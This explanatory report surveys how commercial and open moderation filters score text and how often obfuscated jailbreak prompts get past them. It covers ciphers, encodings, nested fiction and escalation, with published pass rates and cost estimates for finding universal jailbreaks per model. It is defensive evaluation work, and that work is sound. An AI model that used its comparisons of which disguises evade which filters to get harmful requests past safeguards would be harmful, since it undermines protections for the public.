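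Anthropic may also apply a default intervention that leaves no label. It describes classifiers that can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, when they detect a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. If Claude then declines, the answer looks like an ordinary refusal even though the classifier contributed to it.

### The same model on different platforms

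Large AI models are often available from several companies, and the default checks can depend on which company hosts the model. OpenAI's own API has no general blocking filter by default, but the same OpenAI model in Foundry comes with Microsoft's default guardrail, which is part of the platform. A developer who moves an application from OpenAI to Microsoft without changing the model can find that prompts that used to get an answer now return an error.

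Anthropic's classifiers also run when other companies' platforms host Claude. Anthropic lists its streaming refusals as available on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on its own API. A customer who uses Claude on Bedrock without a guardrail therefore still gets Anthropic's checks, while a customer who uses an open model there may have only that model's training and whatever AWS detects afterwards.

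However, the same model can temporarily have a newer classifier on one platform than on another. For example, when Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models on August 6, 2026, it released the update on its own apps and platform first and promised it for Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry later.

Filters can also change while the settings stay the same. AWS automatically updates the models behind its Bedrock guardrails and recommends that customers keep testing them. Google, on its cloud version, doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released. A bypass test of a Bedrock guardrail can therefore go out of date, while a test of Google's adjustable filter should remain valid for that model version.

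### Two requests under the default settings

Which provider has the strictest defaults depends on the request. Suppose first that someone makes an undisguised request for a series of messages to bully a named classmate. Microsoft's default filter should block the prompt or the answer, because its definition of medium-severity hate includes bullying and intimidation of individuals. Google has a harassment filter, but it is off by default. OpenAI has a harassment score, but the developer has to request it and act on it. Bedrock's insult filter works only within a guardrail that the customer has created. Anthropic's "general harms" category might cover the request, but its documentation is unclear. With most of these services, the main obstacle is the model's own refusal.

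If a user asks for a program that steals passwords, Anthropic's classifier should stop the request because its cyber category explicitly covers malware. Google includes cyberattacks among the harms it always protects against, though this protection may come from training rather than a filter. None of Microsoft's four harm categories covers malware, so the plain request would probably reach the model. Microsoft's default jailbreak check might block the same request disguised as a role-play, so the disguise could make the request more likely to trigger a filter.

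Microsoft's defaults are the strongest of the group against bullying but among the weaker ones against malware. Anthropic's are clearly strong against malware, but it is uncertain how well they stop bullying. "Default moderation" can mean a broad content filter, a set of classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, or hardly any text filtering, so a published bypass rate is difficult to interpret without the provider, model and date.

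## How do moderation classifiers decide, and why does obfuscated text get past some of them?

A provider's filters can act only on the scores that a classifier gives the text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI built the first version of its moderation model. OpenAI started with a small GPT model that had already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. It replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with eight small networks called heads, one for each category of harm. Each head turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. The heads work independently, so a text can score high in several categories or in none.

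The filter then compares the score for each category, s, with a threshold, t, and flags the text when s ≥ t. A lower threshold is therefore stricter.

Other classifiers output their verdict as a word. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" based on a score for each word. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, read these scores directly and counted a prompt as blocked when "unsafe" outscored "safe".

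The scores below are invented. They show how one classifier might rate a request for shoplifting advice, two disguised versions of that request, and a harmless question about shoplifting.

| Text | Score for illicit advice | Lenient threshold (0.7) | Strict threshold (0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plain request | 0.92 | Flagged | Flagged |
| The same request inside a story | 0.41 | Not flagged | Flagged |
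| The same request in a cipher | 0.02 | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| A shop manager asking how to spot shoplifters | 0.35 | Not flagged | Flagged |

Lowering the threshold only helps when the disguised text still has features the classifier can recognise. The strict threshold catches the story, but it also flags the shop manager's message. It misses the cipher, and a threshold low enough to catch it would flag a great deal of ordinary text.

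### Probability and severity

According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the company calibrated the current model's scores to represent the probability that a text violates its policy, not how harmful the text is. If the calibration were perfect, about 80 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.8 would be violations.

Google's filter in the Gemini API also grades how likely content is to be unsafe, whereas Microsoft's grades how severe it is. Google's filter may therefore rate "The robot punched me" as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second sentence is more violent.

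OpenAI accounts for severity partly by giving more serious content its own categories. It scores graphic violence separately from violence, and threatening harassment separately from harassment, so a developer can set a stricter threshold for the more serious category.

Obfuscation can defeat both probability scores and severity grades. A probability score tends to fall when the classifier can't reliably identify what a text means, even if the decoded request would be very dangerous. Severity grades have a similar weakness, because the classifier has to recognise the content before it can grade it.

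### How accurate is OpenAI's moderation model?

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2, 2026) describes the model behind its current moderation service. OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time, and released it in September 2024. Its 13 categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, most of them with subcategories.

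OpenAI trained its moderation classifier partly by active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose the examples that people label for the next version. This helps because harmful text is rare. When Markov and colleagues sampled users' prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm, so people labelling random prompts would have found very few examples. Instead, the team used the existing model to score a large random sample, then chose some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In an experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen only at random.

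Active learning is probably less effective for disguised prompts. If a classifier gives an enciphered prompt a score of 0.02, the score is neither high nor near 0.5, so the prompt can enter the training data only through random selection. Such prompts will be extremely rare in the random sample, and the person labelling one has to realise what it means. Active learning therefore does more to correct a classifier's doubtful decisions than to find what it misses completely. OpenAI also adds synthetic examples, which could supply some of the missing cases if they include disguised text.

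OpenAI reports the model's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. If a test set contains 100 harmful texts and the classifier flags 80 texts, of which 60 are harmful, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, and the area under it summarises how well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. A perfect classifier has an area of 1.

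OpenAI's figures range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. Violence scores 0.875, harassment 0.832 and hate 0.790. The three categories that cover instructions are all among the five lowest: illicit advice (0.747), illicit advice involving violence (0.725) and self-harm instructions (0.673). This is a concern because many jailbreaks try to obtain instructions.

A classifier's detection rate depends on the threshold, so an area of 0.747 doesn't mean that it catches 74.7% of requests for illicit advice. A classifier that guessed at random would get an area roughly equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set. Rarer categories therefore tend to have lower figures, so the categories aren't fully comparable.

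The tests also date from the model's release in September 2024, and OpenAI reports none on obfuscated text. The public datasets it lists come largely from tweets, forum posts and online comments. The figures therefore measure how well the model classifies ordinary writing, and it could still do badly on encoded prompts in a category where its figure is high.

Translation is the only disguise on which OpenAI has published relevant results. Only about 5% of the 2022 model's training samples were in languages other than English. In OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, the 2024 model did better than its predecessor in 98% of them, with an average improvement of 42%. For languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Swati, the improvement was 70%. Translating a harmful request probably hides it from OpenAI's moderation model less well than it used to.

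### Why disguise works

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier is never given the safety policy. It infers the rules from what texts labelled unsafe have in common, much of which is vocabulary. Disguised text is rare in the training data, so the classifier has few examples of it to learn from.

Markov and colleagues measured how much their classifier relied on a few words. They kept deleting pieces of training texts until the score dropped below 0.8, which cut the average text from 722 characters to about 16. They estimated that around 97% of these key fragments were unsafe, so the classifier had mostly learned the right words. But when so few words determine the score, changing how they are written can remove most of the evidence. They acknowledged that the model was "not strong at handling typos and adversarial inputs". The 2024 model has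 a much more capable base and may cope better with altered spelling.

The classifier may also be weaker than the model it protects. Providers want moderation to be fast and cheap, so they often use a small classifier to guard a large model. The large model can sometimes decode a request that the classifier can't.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of failure in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two open classifiers with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. They disguised 100 harmful prompts in 19 ways and told the classifiers which encoding they had used. Without a disguise, Llama Guard blocked 98 of the prompts and WildGuard blocked 99. With twelve ciphers and machine encodings, neither blocked more than 2. Both did much better when the disguise changed the order of the words but left them intact, blocking 65 and 73 prompts. Results varied widely when the disguise changed the characters, and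 with one such change Llama Guard blocked 85 prompts while WildGuard blocked none. A single detection rate for all obfuscated text is therefore not very informative.

The classifiers probably couldn't decode many of these prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the general-purpose models from which the two classifiers were developed, and Llama Guard's base model completely failed to decode 12 of the 19 disguises, while WildGuard's failed on 14. A cipher is useful to an attacker only if the target model can decode it and the filter can't. Larger models can do better than these base models. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports that GPT-4o exactly decoded 90% of harmless texts in one simple cipher and 86% in another, but failed almost entirely on more complicated ciphers.

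A classifier can also recognise harmful content and still let the prompt through. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by training a simple detector, called a probe, on the classifiers' internal activity while they read plain prompts, then applying it to disguised prompts. For one kind of character change, about 8 of the 100 harmful prompts got past Llama Guard, and about 7 got past WildGuard, even though the probe found signs of their harmful content. Llama Guard missed 17 of the 100 prompts in total, so it may have recognised the harm in nearly half of the prompts it missed. More safety training could plausibly fix these misses, but it is less likely to help with text that the classifier can't decode at all.

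This evidence is only suggestive, because the probe shows that the classifier contains information about the harm, but not that the classifier could have used it for its verdict. Zhang and colleagues also had to discard their most striking early result, in which Llama Guard seemed to recognise 77% of the prompts in one cipher but blocked none. Its base model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe had probably picked up superficial features of the text. For real ciphers, they don't claim to know whether the classifiers recognised anything.

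One remedy is to decode the prompt before classifying it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tests such a defence, which stopped 94% of jailbreak prompts across ten types of attack, at least 36 percentage points more than the ordinary classifiers in the comparison. Its developers built it for disguised prompts, so it may do less well on disguises they didn't anticipate.

### Is there a limit to what a fast filter can catch?

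Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for hiding a message so that opening it takes a certain amount of computation. Making a puzzle is quick, but solving it requires many steps that have to happen one after another. The argument goes as follows:

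1. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and writes it into a prompt that looks like an ordinary harmless one.
2. The model runs for long enough to solve the puzzle, and follows the request.
3. A filter with much less time can't solve it, and has no other way to tell the prompt from a harmless one.
4. The filter therefore has to let the harmful prompt through or block harmless prompts as well.

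The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a model that the researchers designed for the proof, whose behaviour they admit may be contrived. It doesn't show how often real filters fail, but it rules out a general guarantee that a prompt filter can protect any model while using less computing time than that model. The proof doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, but running one would roughly double the computation for each request.

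### When the output filter gets a second chance

An output filter can catch a disguised request that the input filter missed if the model answers in plain language. Maskey and colleagues tested safeguards on both the model's input and its output. They gave GPT-4o texts in four simple ciphers and asked it to decode them. Some texts were harmless, some were harmful requests, and some were the opening lines of harmful answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o decoded a text exactly, averaged over the four ciphers.

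| Safeguard | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Filter for improbable-looking prompts | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 49% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o checking its own answer | 48% | 6% | 2% |

Llama Guard made almost no difference when it checked the prompt, but it stopped most of the harmful text when it checked the answer. The averages understate this effect because GPT-4o did poorly on two of the ciphers even without a safeguard. For the two ciphers it could read well, GPT-4o still decoded more than 90% of the harmful answers when Llama Guard checked the prompt, and about 22% when Llama Guard checked the answer.

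The filter for improbable-looking prompts judges text by its appearance, so it can block harmless prompts and miss harmful ones. It stopped nearly every prompt in one cipher, harmful or not, and almost none in another.

Checking the answer also had a drawback. Maskey and colleagues argue that decoding a harmful request isn't harmful in itself, so they count the low figures for harmful requests as excessive blocking. A provider might accept this, since few customers need to decode such requests. The study measured only decoding, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o would have carried out the requests. Still, it is good evidence that the same classifier can be far more useful when it checks the model's output instead of the prompt.

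An encoded answer removes this second chance, and splitting a request into several harmless-looking parts weakens it, because each answer may look harmless too. Some answers are also harmful in ways that are hard to see, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients, an example from Ball and colleagues. They prove that, in some settings of this kind, even an output filter with more computing time than the model can't separate harmful answers from safe ones. Plainly written instructions for making a weapon are much easier for an output filter to detect.

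### Small classifiers, jailbreak detectors and reasoning judges

Instead of a small classifier, a provider can use a reasoning model as a judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares two versions of the same small Llama model, trained on the same data with and without written reasoning. They scored 81.35 and 81.42 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. A different classifier, with only 395 million parameters and no reasoning, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning judge. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for checks on answers, where a classifier without reasoning scored 77.31 on average and a larger reasoning judge scored 76.56.

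The small classifier in Na's study had a bigger advantage when false positives had to be rare. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless items, it caught 44.8% of harmful ones, while the reasoning judge caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to the judge's scores clustering near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

However, Na used standard moderation benchmarks, not encoded prompts. Na suggests that these benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results, and expects reasoning to help more with decisions that take several steps. Decoding a cipher and then judging the result is one such decision, so reasoning judges may have an advantage with disguised text, which Na's tests couldn't show.

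A reasoning judge can also read the policy it has to apply. OpenAI released two open models that do this, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and developers can change the policy without retraining the models. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model applied several policies to a text without a mistake in 46.3% of cases. GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model, did so in 43.2%. But OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power.

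*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that five large language models took between 4 and 24 seconds per decision when used as judges. Microsoft's checks add about a tenth of a second or less. Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing any text, took 0.7 seconds but flagged more harmless requests than the large models did.

Dedicated jailbreak detectors look for attempts to manipulate the model rather than for harmful subjects. Examples include Meta's Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version has only 86 million parameters, and Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, which treats encoding as a type of attack. Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that Llama Guard or WildGuard reacted to the mere appearance of an encoding, so a jailbreak detector could add a signal that these classifiers lack. But programmers often send encoded data for innocent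 reasons, and a detector that reacts to the format alone would flag their prompts too.

Providers can combine these methods. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which an internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews. This saves computing power, although safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. But if the small classifier doesn't flag an encoded prompt as relevant, the prompt never reaches the reasoning model, which might have decoded it. Running the small classifier on the answer as well reduces this risk, as long as the answer is in plain language.

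## How often do obfuscated prompts pass when filters and model are tested together?

How often obfuscated prompts pass depends mostly on the filter. In the most detailed public test, Xin and colleagues encrypted harmful requests, placed them inside programming tasks, and gave them to GPT-4o. OpenAI's moderation service flagged neither the prompt nor the answer in 41% of cases. When the filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figure fell to 2%.

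The researchers attached the filters themselves, so neither setup is a provider's default. The 41% figure applies when a developer requests OpenAI's moderation scores and blocks everything flagged.

### How the test worked

Xin and colleagues took harmful prompts from five existing test sets and removed duplicates, which left 417 prompts in 10 categories. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, a request for a tutorial on making a bomb is paired with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

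They then disguised the harmful prompts with ten published jailbreak methods. Some search automatically for wording that works, or have a second language model rewrite the request until it works. Others obfuscate the request by encrypting it, splitting it up, nesting it in fiction, hiding it in an innocuous task or approaching it gradually over several turns. Not every method has results for every model. The gradual method, for instance, has results only for the two GPT models.

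The seven target models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and five small open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. All are now old. The GPT-4 Turbo version dates from November 2023 and the GPT-4o version from November 2024.

The six filters were quite different from each other:

- OpenAI's moderation model, in its latest version
- Llama Guard, the open classifier from Meta
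- Prompt-Guard, Meta's small detector for jailbreaks and injected instructions
- InjecGuard, a similar detector whose developers tried to reduce false positives
- GradSafe, which examines how a prompt would affect a language model's internals and can only check prompts
- o3, which simply received the text and a question about whether it described harmful behaviour

GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on whether it served the harmful goal. The researchers limited answers to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so the results don't cover harmful material that would appear after that point.

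### The encrypted requests

The table shows the results for encrypted requests to GPT-4o. The last two columns come from a separate run on the original, undisguised prompts.

| Filter | Encrypted prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation | 10% | 59% | 41% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 96% | 6% |
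| Prompt-Guard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 0% | Not checked | 100% | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% | 99% | 14% |

Encryption cut the share of prompts that OpenAI's moderation model flagged from 77% to 10%, so a developer who screened only the prompts would have stopped very few. Most of the detections came from the answers, which GPT-4o often wrote in readable language. With both checks, 41% of the prompts passed. The output check alone would have given the same pass rate, so nearly every prompt flagged at the input must also have produced a flagged answer. The input check also added nothing measurable for GPT-4 Turbo, where the service flagged 1% of the prompts and 53% of the answers, for a pass rate of 47%.

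How well a filter caught plain harmful prompts did not reliably predict how well it caught encrypted ones. GradSafe caught 97% of the plain prompts but none of the encrypted ones, while InjecGuard missed more than half of the plain prompts but caught all of the encrypted ones.

### What the pass rate leaves open

The 41% pass rate includes prompts that GPT-4o refused or failed to decode. Without any filter, 71% of the encrypted requests got a harmful answer. These two figures bound the end-to-end success rate but don't determine it.

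Take 100 prompts, of which 71 draw a harmful answer and 41 go unflagged.

1. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer. At most 41 prompts meet that condition, so end-to-end success can't exceed 41%.
2. The filter flags the other 59. Even if every one of those flags fell on a prompt that had drawn a harmful answer, 71 − 59 = 12 harmful answers would still get through. End-to-end success is therefore at least 12%.

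In general, if A is the attack success rate, P the pass rate and E the end-to-end success rate, then

max(0, A + P − 1) ≤ E ≤ min(A, P).

If flags and successes were unrelated, end-to-end success (E) would be 0.71 × 0.41, or about 29%. The true figure is probably lower, since a harmful answer should be more likely to trigger the output filter than a refusal or a garbled reply. With o3 as the filter, the same calculation gives 0% to 2%.

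The researchers had both the judge's and the filter's verdicts for every prompt, so they could have reported the exact figure. However, they break down detections by whether the attack succeeded only for Mistral 7B.

The next table applies the formula to four kinds of disguise, with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. The published figures are rounded, so each limit could be off by about a percentage point.

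| Disguise | Model | Pass rate | Attack success rate | End-to-end success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted, inside a programming task | GPT-4o | 41% | 71% | 12–41% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 54% | 1–47% |
| Reworded, inside an innocuous task | GPT-4o | 39% | 76% | 15–39% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 90% | 22–32% |
| Nested fiction | GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 0–5% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 27% | 6% | 0–6% |
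| Gradual escalation over several turns | GPT-4o | 23% | 43% | 0–23% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 22% | 32% | 0–22% |

The strongest evidence against the moderation service comes from the reworded requests. On GPT-4 Turbo, at least 22% of them produced a harmful answer that the service didn't flag. Encrypted requests had a much higher pass rate on the same model, but the figures don't rule out that almost none of them succeeded.

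### Impossible numbers

Some of the published figures can't be right. A prompt flagged at the input or output doesn't count as a pass, so the pass rate can't be higher than one minus either detection rate. For a filter like GradSafe, which checks only prompts, the pass rate has to equal one minus the input detection rate.

The results for the two GPT models cover eight jailbreak methods and six filters, or 96 combinations. In nine of these, the figures contradict each other by more than rounding could explain. For example, OpenAI's service supposedly flagged 76% of the prompts from one automated method on GPT-4o, so at most 24% could pass, but the listed pass rate is 39%. That pass rate and the output detection rate are identical to those for the reworded requests, as are all the figures for Llama Guard and Prompt-Guard, so someone may have copied numbers into the wrong row.

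Other figures also appear to have been copied. For encrypted requests, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B have identical input and output figures for five of the six filters. Shared prompts could explain the matching input figures, but not the matching output figures, because the two models must have written different answers. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's figures for split-up requests are the same as those for a method that rewrites prompts automatically, so the table above leaves out split-up requests.

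The figures for encrypted requests on GPT-4o are possible for all six filters. The two rows for reworded requests give possible figures for OpenAI's service, but each also contains an impossible figure for another filter, so they are somewhat less reliable.

The description of the filters has problems too. The researchers label the instructions they gave to the reasoning model as for o1, an earlier model, so it is somewhat unclear which model produced the o3 figures. They also describe the original Llama Guard but link to its third version. These problems don't change the broad pattern, but a difference of a few percentage points in this study is weak evidence.

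### Are the filters winning?

Xin and colleagues conclude that filters are currently "winning" because at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak method they tried. They say false positives remain a problem and suggest that developers now focus on reducing them.

The choice of filter matters a lot. The researchers' two main examples are Prompt-Guard and o3. Prompt-Guard flagged all 417 harmless prompts, even though the researchers had set it to flag only prompts whose combined score for jailbreaks and injected instructions reached 0.99. A filter that blocks everything will also block every jailbreak, so Prompt-Guard's results don't show whether filters are winning against jailbreaks.

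o3 did much better, with a pass rate of 6% or less for all eight methods on both GPT models. However, it also flagged 14% of the 417 harmless prompts. These were deliberately close to harmful topics, so o3 would presumably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic. Checking both the prompt and the answer took o3 about seven seconds and cost almost a cent, while OpenAI's moderation service took less than half a second and is free. A provider could afford to use o3 for occasional high-risk requests, but running it on every chat message by default would be expensive.

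OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard are closer to what a developer would run. Both flagged only 5% or 6% of the harmless prompts. Encrypted requests to GPT-4o passed 41% of the time with OpenAI's service and 13% of the time with Llama Guard, so the filters don't seem to reliably stop this kind of disguise.

The researchers also compare pass rates with attack success rates, and count a result as good for the filter when the pass rate is lower. This can be misleading. Nested fiction on GPT-4 Turbo counts as a bad result for OpenAI's service because the pass rate (27%) is higher than the attack success rate (6%), even though at most 6% of the requests could have succeeded. Encrypted requests on GPT-4o count as a good result because the pass rate (41%) is lower than the attack success rate (71%), even though at least 12% of the requests passed the filter and succeeded. A better comparison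 would be between the attack success rate without the filter and the end-to-end success rate with it.

On GPT-4o, the encrypted requests had one of the highest pass rates against OpenAI's service, and only the reworded requests had a higher attack success rate. This doesn't fit their other suggestion, that attacks which evade detection succeed less often as a result.

#### Recognising the request or only the disguise

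InjecGuard may be the best evidence for the researchers' view. It flagged every encrypted prompt and only 6% of the harmless ones, and it takes a small fraction of a second. But the harmless prompts weren't encrypted, so InjecGuard could just be reacting to the programming task and the decryption code around the request.

Zhang and colleagues' general objection to the study is that a block rate doesn't show whether a filter detected the hidden request or only the form of the attack. A filter that detects only the form is likely to fail when the form changes. In their own tests of open classifiers, they therefore ran harmless prompts through the same disguises, and also put plain text inside the wording that normally surrounds an encoded request. The second control removed one of their largest remaining results. They also found that two classifiers can differ by 22 percentage points in how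 often they block undisguised harmless prompts, so a block rate for disguised prompts means little on its own.

Xin and colleagues tested no disguised harmless prompts, so their false positive rates can't show whether any of the six filters detects harm or just reacts to the disguise. The output results are some evidence that o3 detects harm, because it also flagged 95% of the answers, which were usually not disguised. However, the prompts and answers may share other clues that o3 reacts to.

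#### Attacks designed for the model alone

The ten jailbreak methods were designed to overcome a model's training, and the researchers used the official version of each without adapting it to the filters. Real attackers can try again when a filter blocks them. The results therefore show how filters handle published methods reused unchanged, which probably describes a lot of misuse but not the most determined kind.

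In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested adaptive attacks on two old open models protected by seven safeguards, including a classifier that checked both prompts and answers. The classifier reduced one automated attack's success rate on Vicuna 7B from 74% to 3%. A different automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier, so a single success rate can't describe how strong the classifier is.

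They also explain why it is necessary to test the layers together. Suppose that two safeguards see the same prompts, and let through the shares p₁ and p₂. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share that gets past both from 1% to 5.5%.

Even this formula assumes that both safeguards see exactly the same text. In a real service, one layer may change what the next receives, and attackers try to get past all the layers together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined separate measurements of each safeguard, the estimated attack success rate was lower than the rate they measured against the full stack in every comparison precise enough to tell. Their combined estimate also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

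### Tests of current models

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 version of this test that puts current models behind a provider's default filters and reports pass rates for a broad range of harms. The closest is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. It tested the flagship models of four companies through the companies' own APIs in June and July 2026, so whatever safeguards the providers ran were in place. The harmful requests covered only weapons and cyberattacks.

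The researchers assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, including role-play, fake documents, translation, text encodings and altered characters. A program combined them at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it passed three rounds in a given subject, such as chemistry. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72.

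| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in at least one subject on Grok 4.5, compared with almost half on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimate that finding a universal jailbreak at random cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, they estimate that finding one in any given subject would cost more than $14,200, if one exists.

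This measures end-to-end success, which the older study left uncertain, but the results don't include a rate for obfuscated prompts. Most of the jailbreaks combine several techniques, and only some use an encoding or another text transformation. A count of zero doesn't mean that no harmful answer got through, because a jailbreak that worked on 3 of the first 8 requests would have dropped out in the first round.

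The automatic scoring also tends to undercount successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that it had missed about 24% of the successes and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the final round. The high counts for Gemini and Grok may therefore be too low, and the zeros are slightly less reassuring. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider the most effective kind against well-protected models.

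#### How much came from the filters

Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the API blocked them before the model generated anything. The ranges below cover two sets of requests, one more technical and one more openly harmful.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 81–83% | 97–100% | 81–100% | 100% |
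| Chemical | 39% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | 0% | 3–20% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 6–11% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 81–94% | 100% |

The models refused nearly everything that the API let through. Of 360 plain requests, each sent ten times, Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers to 15, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

Random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok in every subject except biology, which was also the subject where their APIs blocked the most requests. This fits the idea that a separate filter helps when a jailbreak defeats the model's refusal, but the companies may also have trained their models more carefully on biology. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial counterexample, because its API rarely blocked plain requests about chemical weapons or explosives, yet none of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal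 in those subjects. Its training may have been enough, or OpenAI may run checks during or after generation, which these figures don't include.

Google's documentation does not specify whether its standing protection against cyberattacks comes from a filter or from the model's training. In the Gemini column, the API blocked none of the plain cyber requests and the model answered none of them, which suggests that the protection comes from training. Random search then found universal cyber jailbreaks for Gemini at an estimated cost of $581 each.

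Timm and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so their 100% block rate for harmful ones doesn't show whether harmless ones would get through. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles whose questions are hidden in stories, gives an idea of how often filters might block harmless requests. The provider's content filters blocked 206 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5 and 585 of 600 by its successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that reached it, so the puzzles weren't too hard for it. Filters blocked no attempts by GPT-6 Astra.

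These puzzles are unusual, so the results don't give a false positive rate for ordinary use. But they are a rare test of harmless text with a hidden question, and the form of the text seems to have mattered. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in a formal version but accepted some written as prose.

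## How do the commercial moderation services score when tested alone?

When researchers send text directly to a moderation service, the results vary widely. OpenAI's service caught 74% of harmful prompts in one benchmark and 7% of attacks in another. Microsoft's caught 59% of the attacks in one test and none of the harmful text about finance in another. Much of the variation comes from what text the researchers sent and which of a company's classifiers they tested.

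### The 7% and 59% figures

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences against prompt attacks. On one of its test sets, with 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts, OpenAI's service had a recall, or detection rate, of 0.074, so it caught about 28 attacks. Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that developers can call separately from any model, had a recall of 0.585 and caught about 220. Their precision implies that both rarely raised false alarms, with OpenAI's service flagging about 0.15% of the harmless prompts and Microsoft's about 0.3%.

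The IBM researchers call this set "out-of-distribution" because it differs from the data they used to train some of their own classifiers. They didn't train OpenAI's or Microsoft's classifiers, so the label is irrelevant to those services, and this is just the smaller of two test sets.

The attacks came from four collections. Two consist of jailbreaks that people shared online, mostly role-play and hypothetical scenarios. A third contains jailbreak attempts from a public chatbot demonstration in spring 2023, and the fourth has 100 plainly worded malicious instructions. The descriptions don't mention ciphers or encodings, so the 7% and 59% figures are weak evidence of how the services handle encoded prompts.

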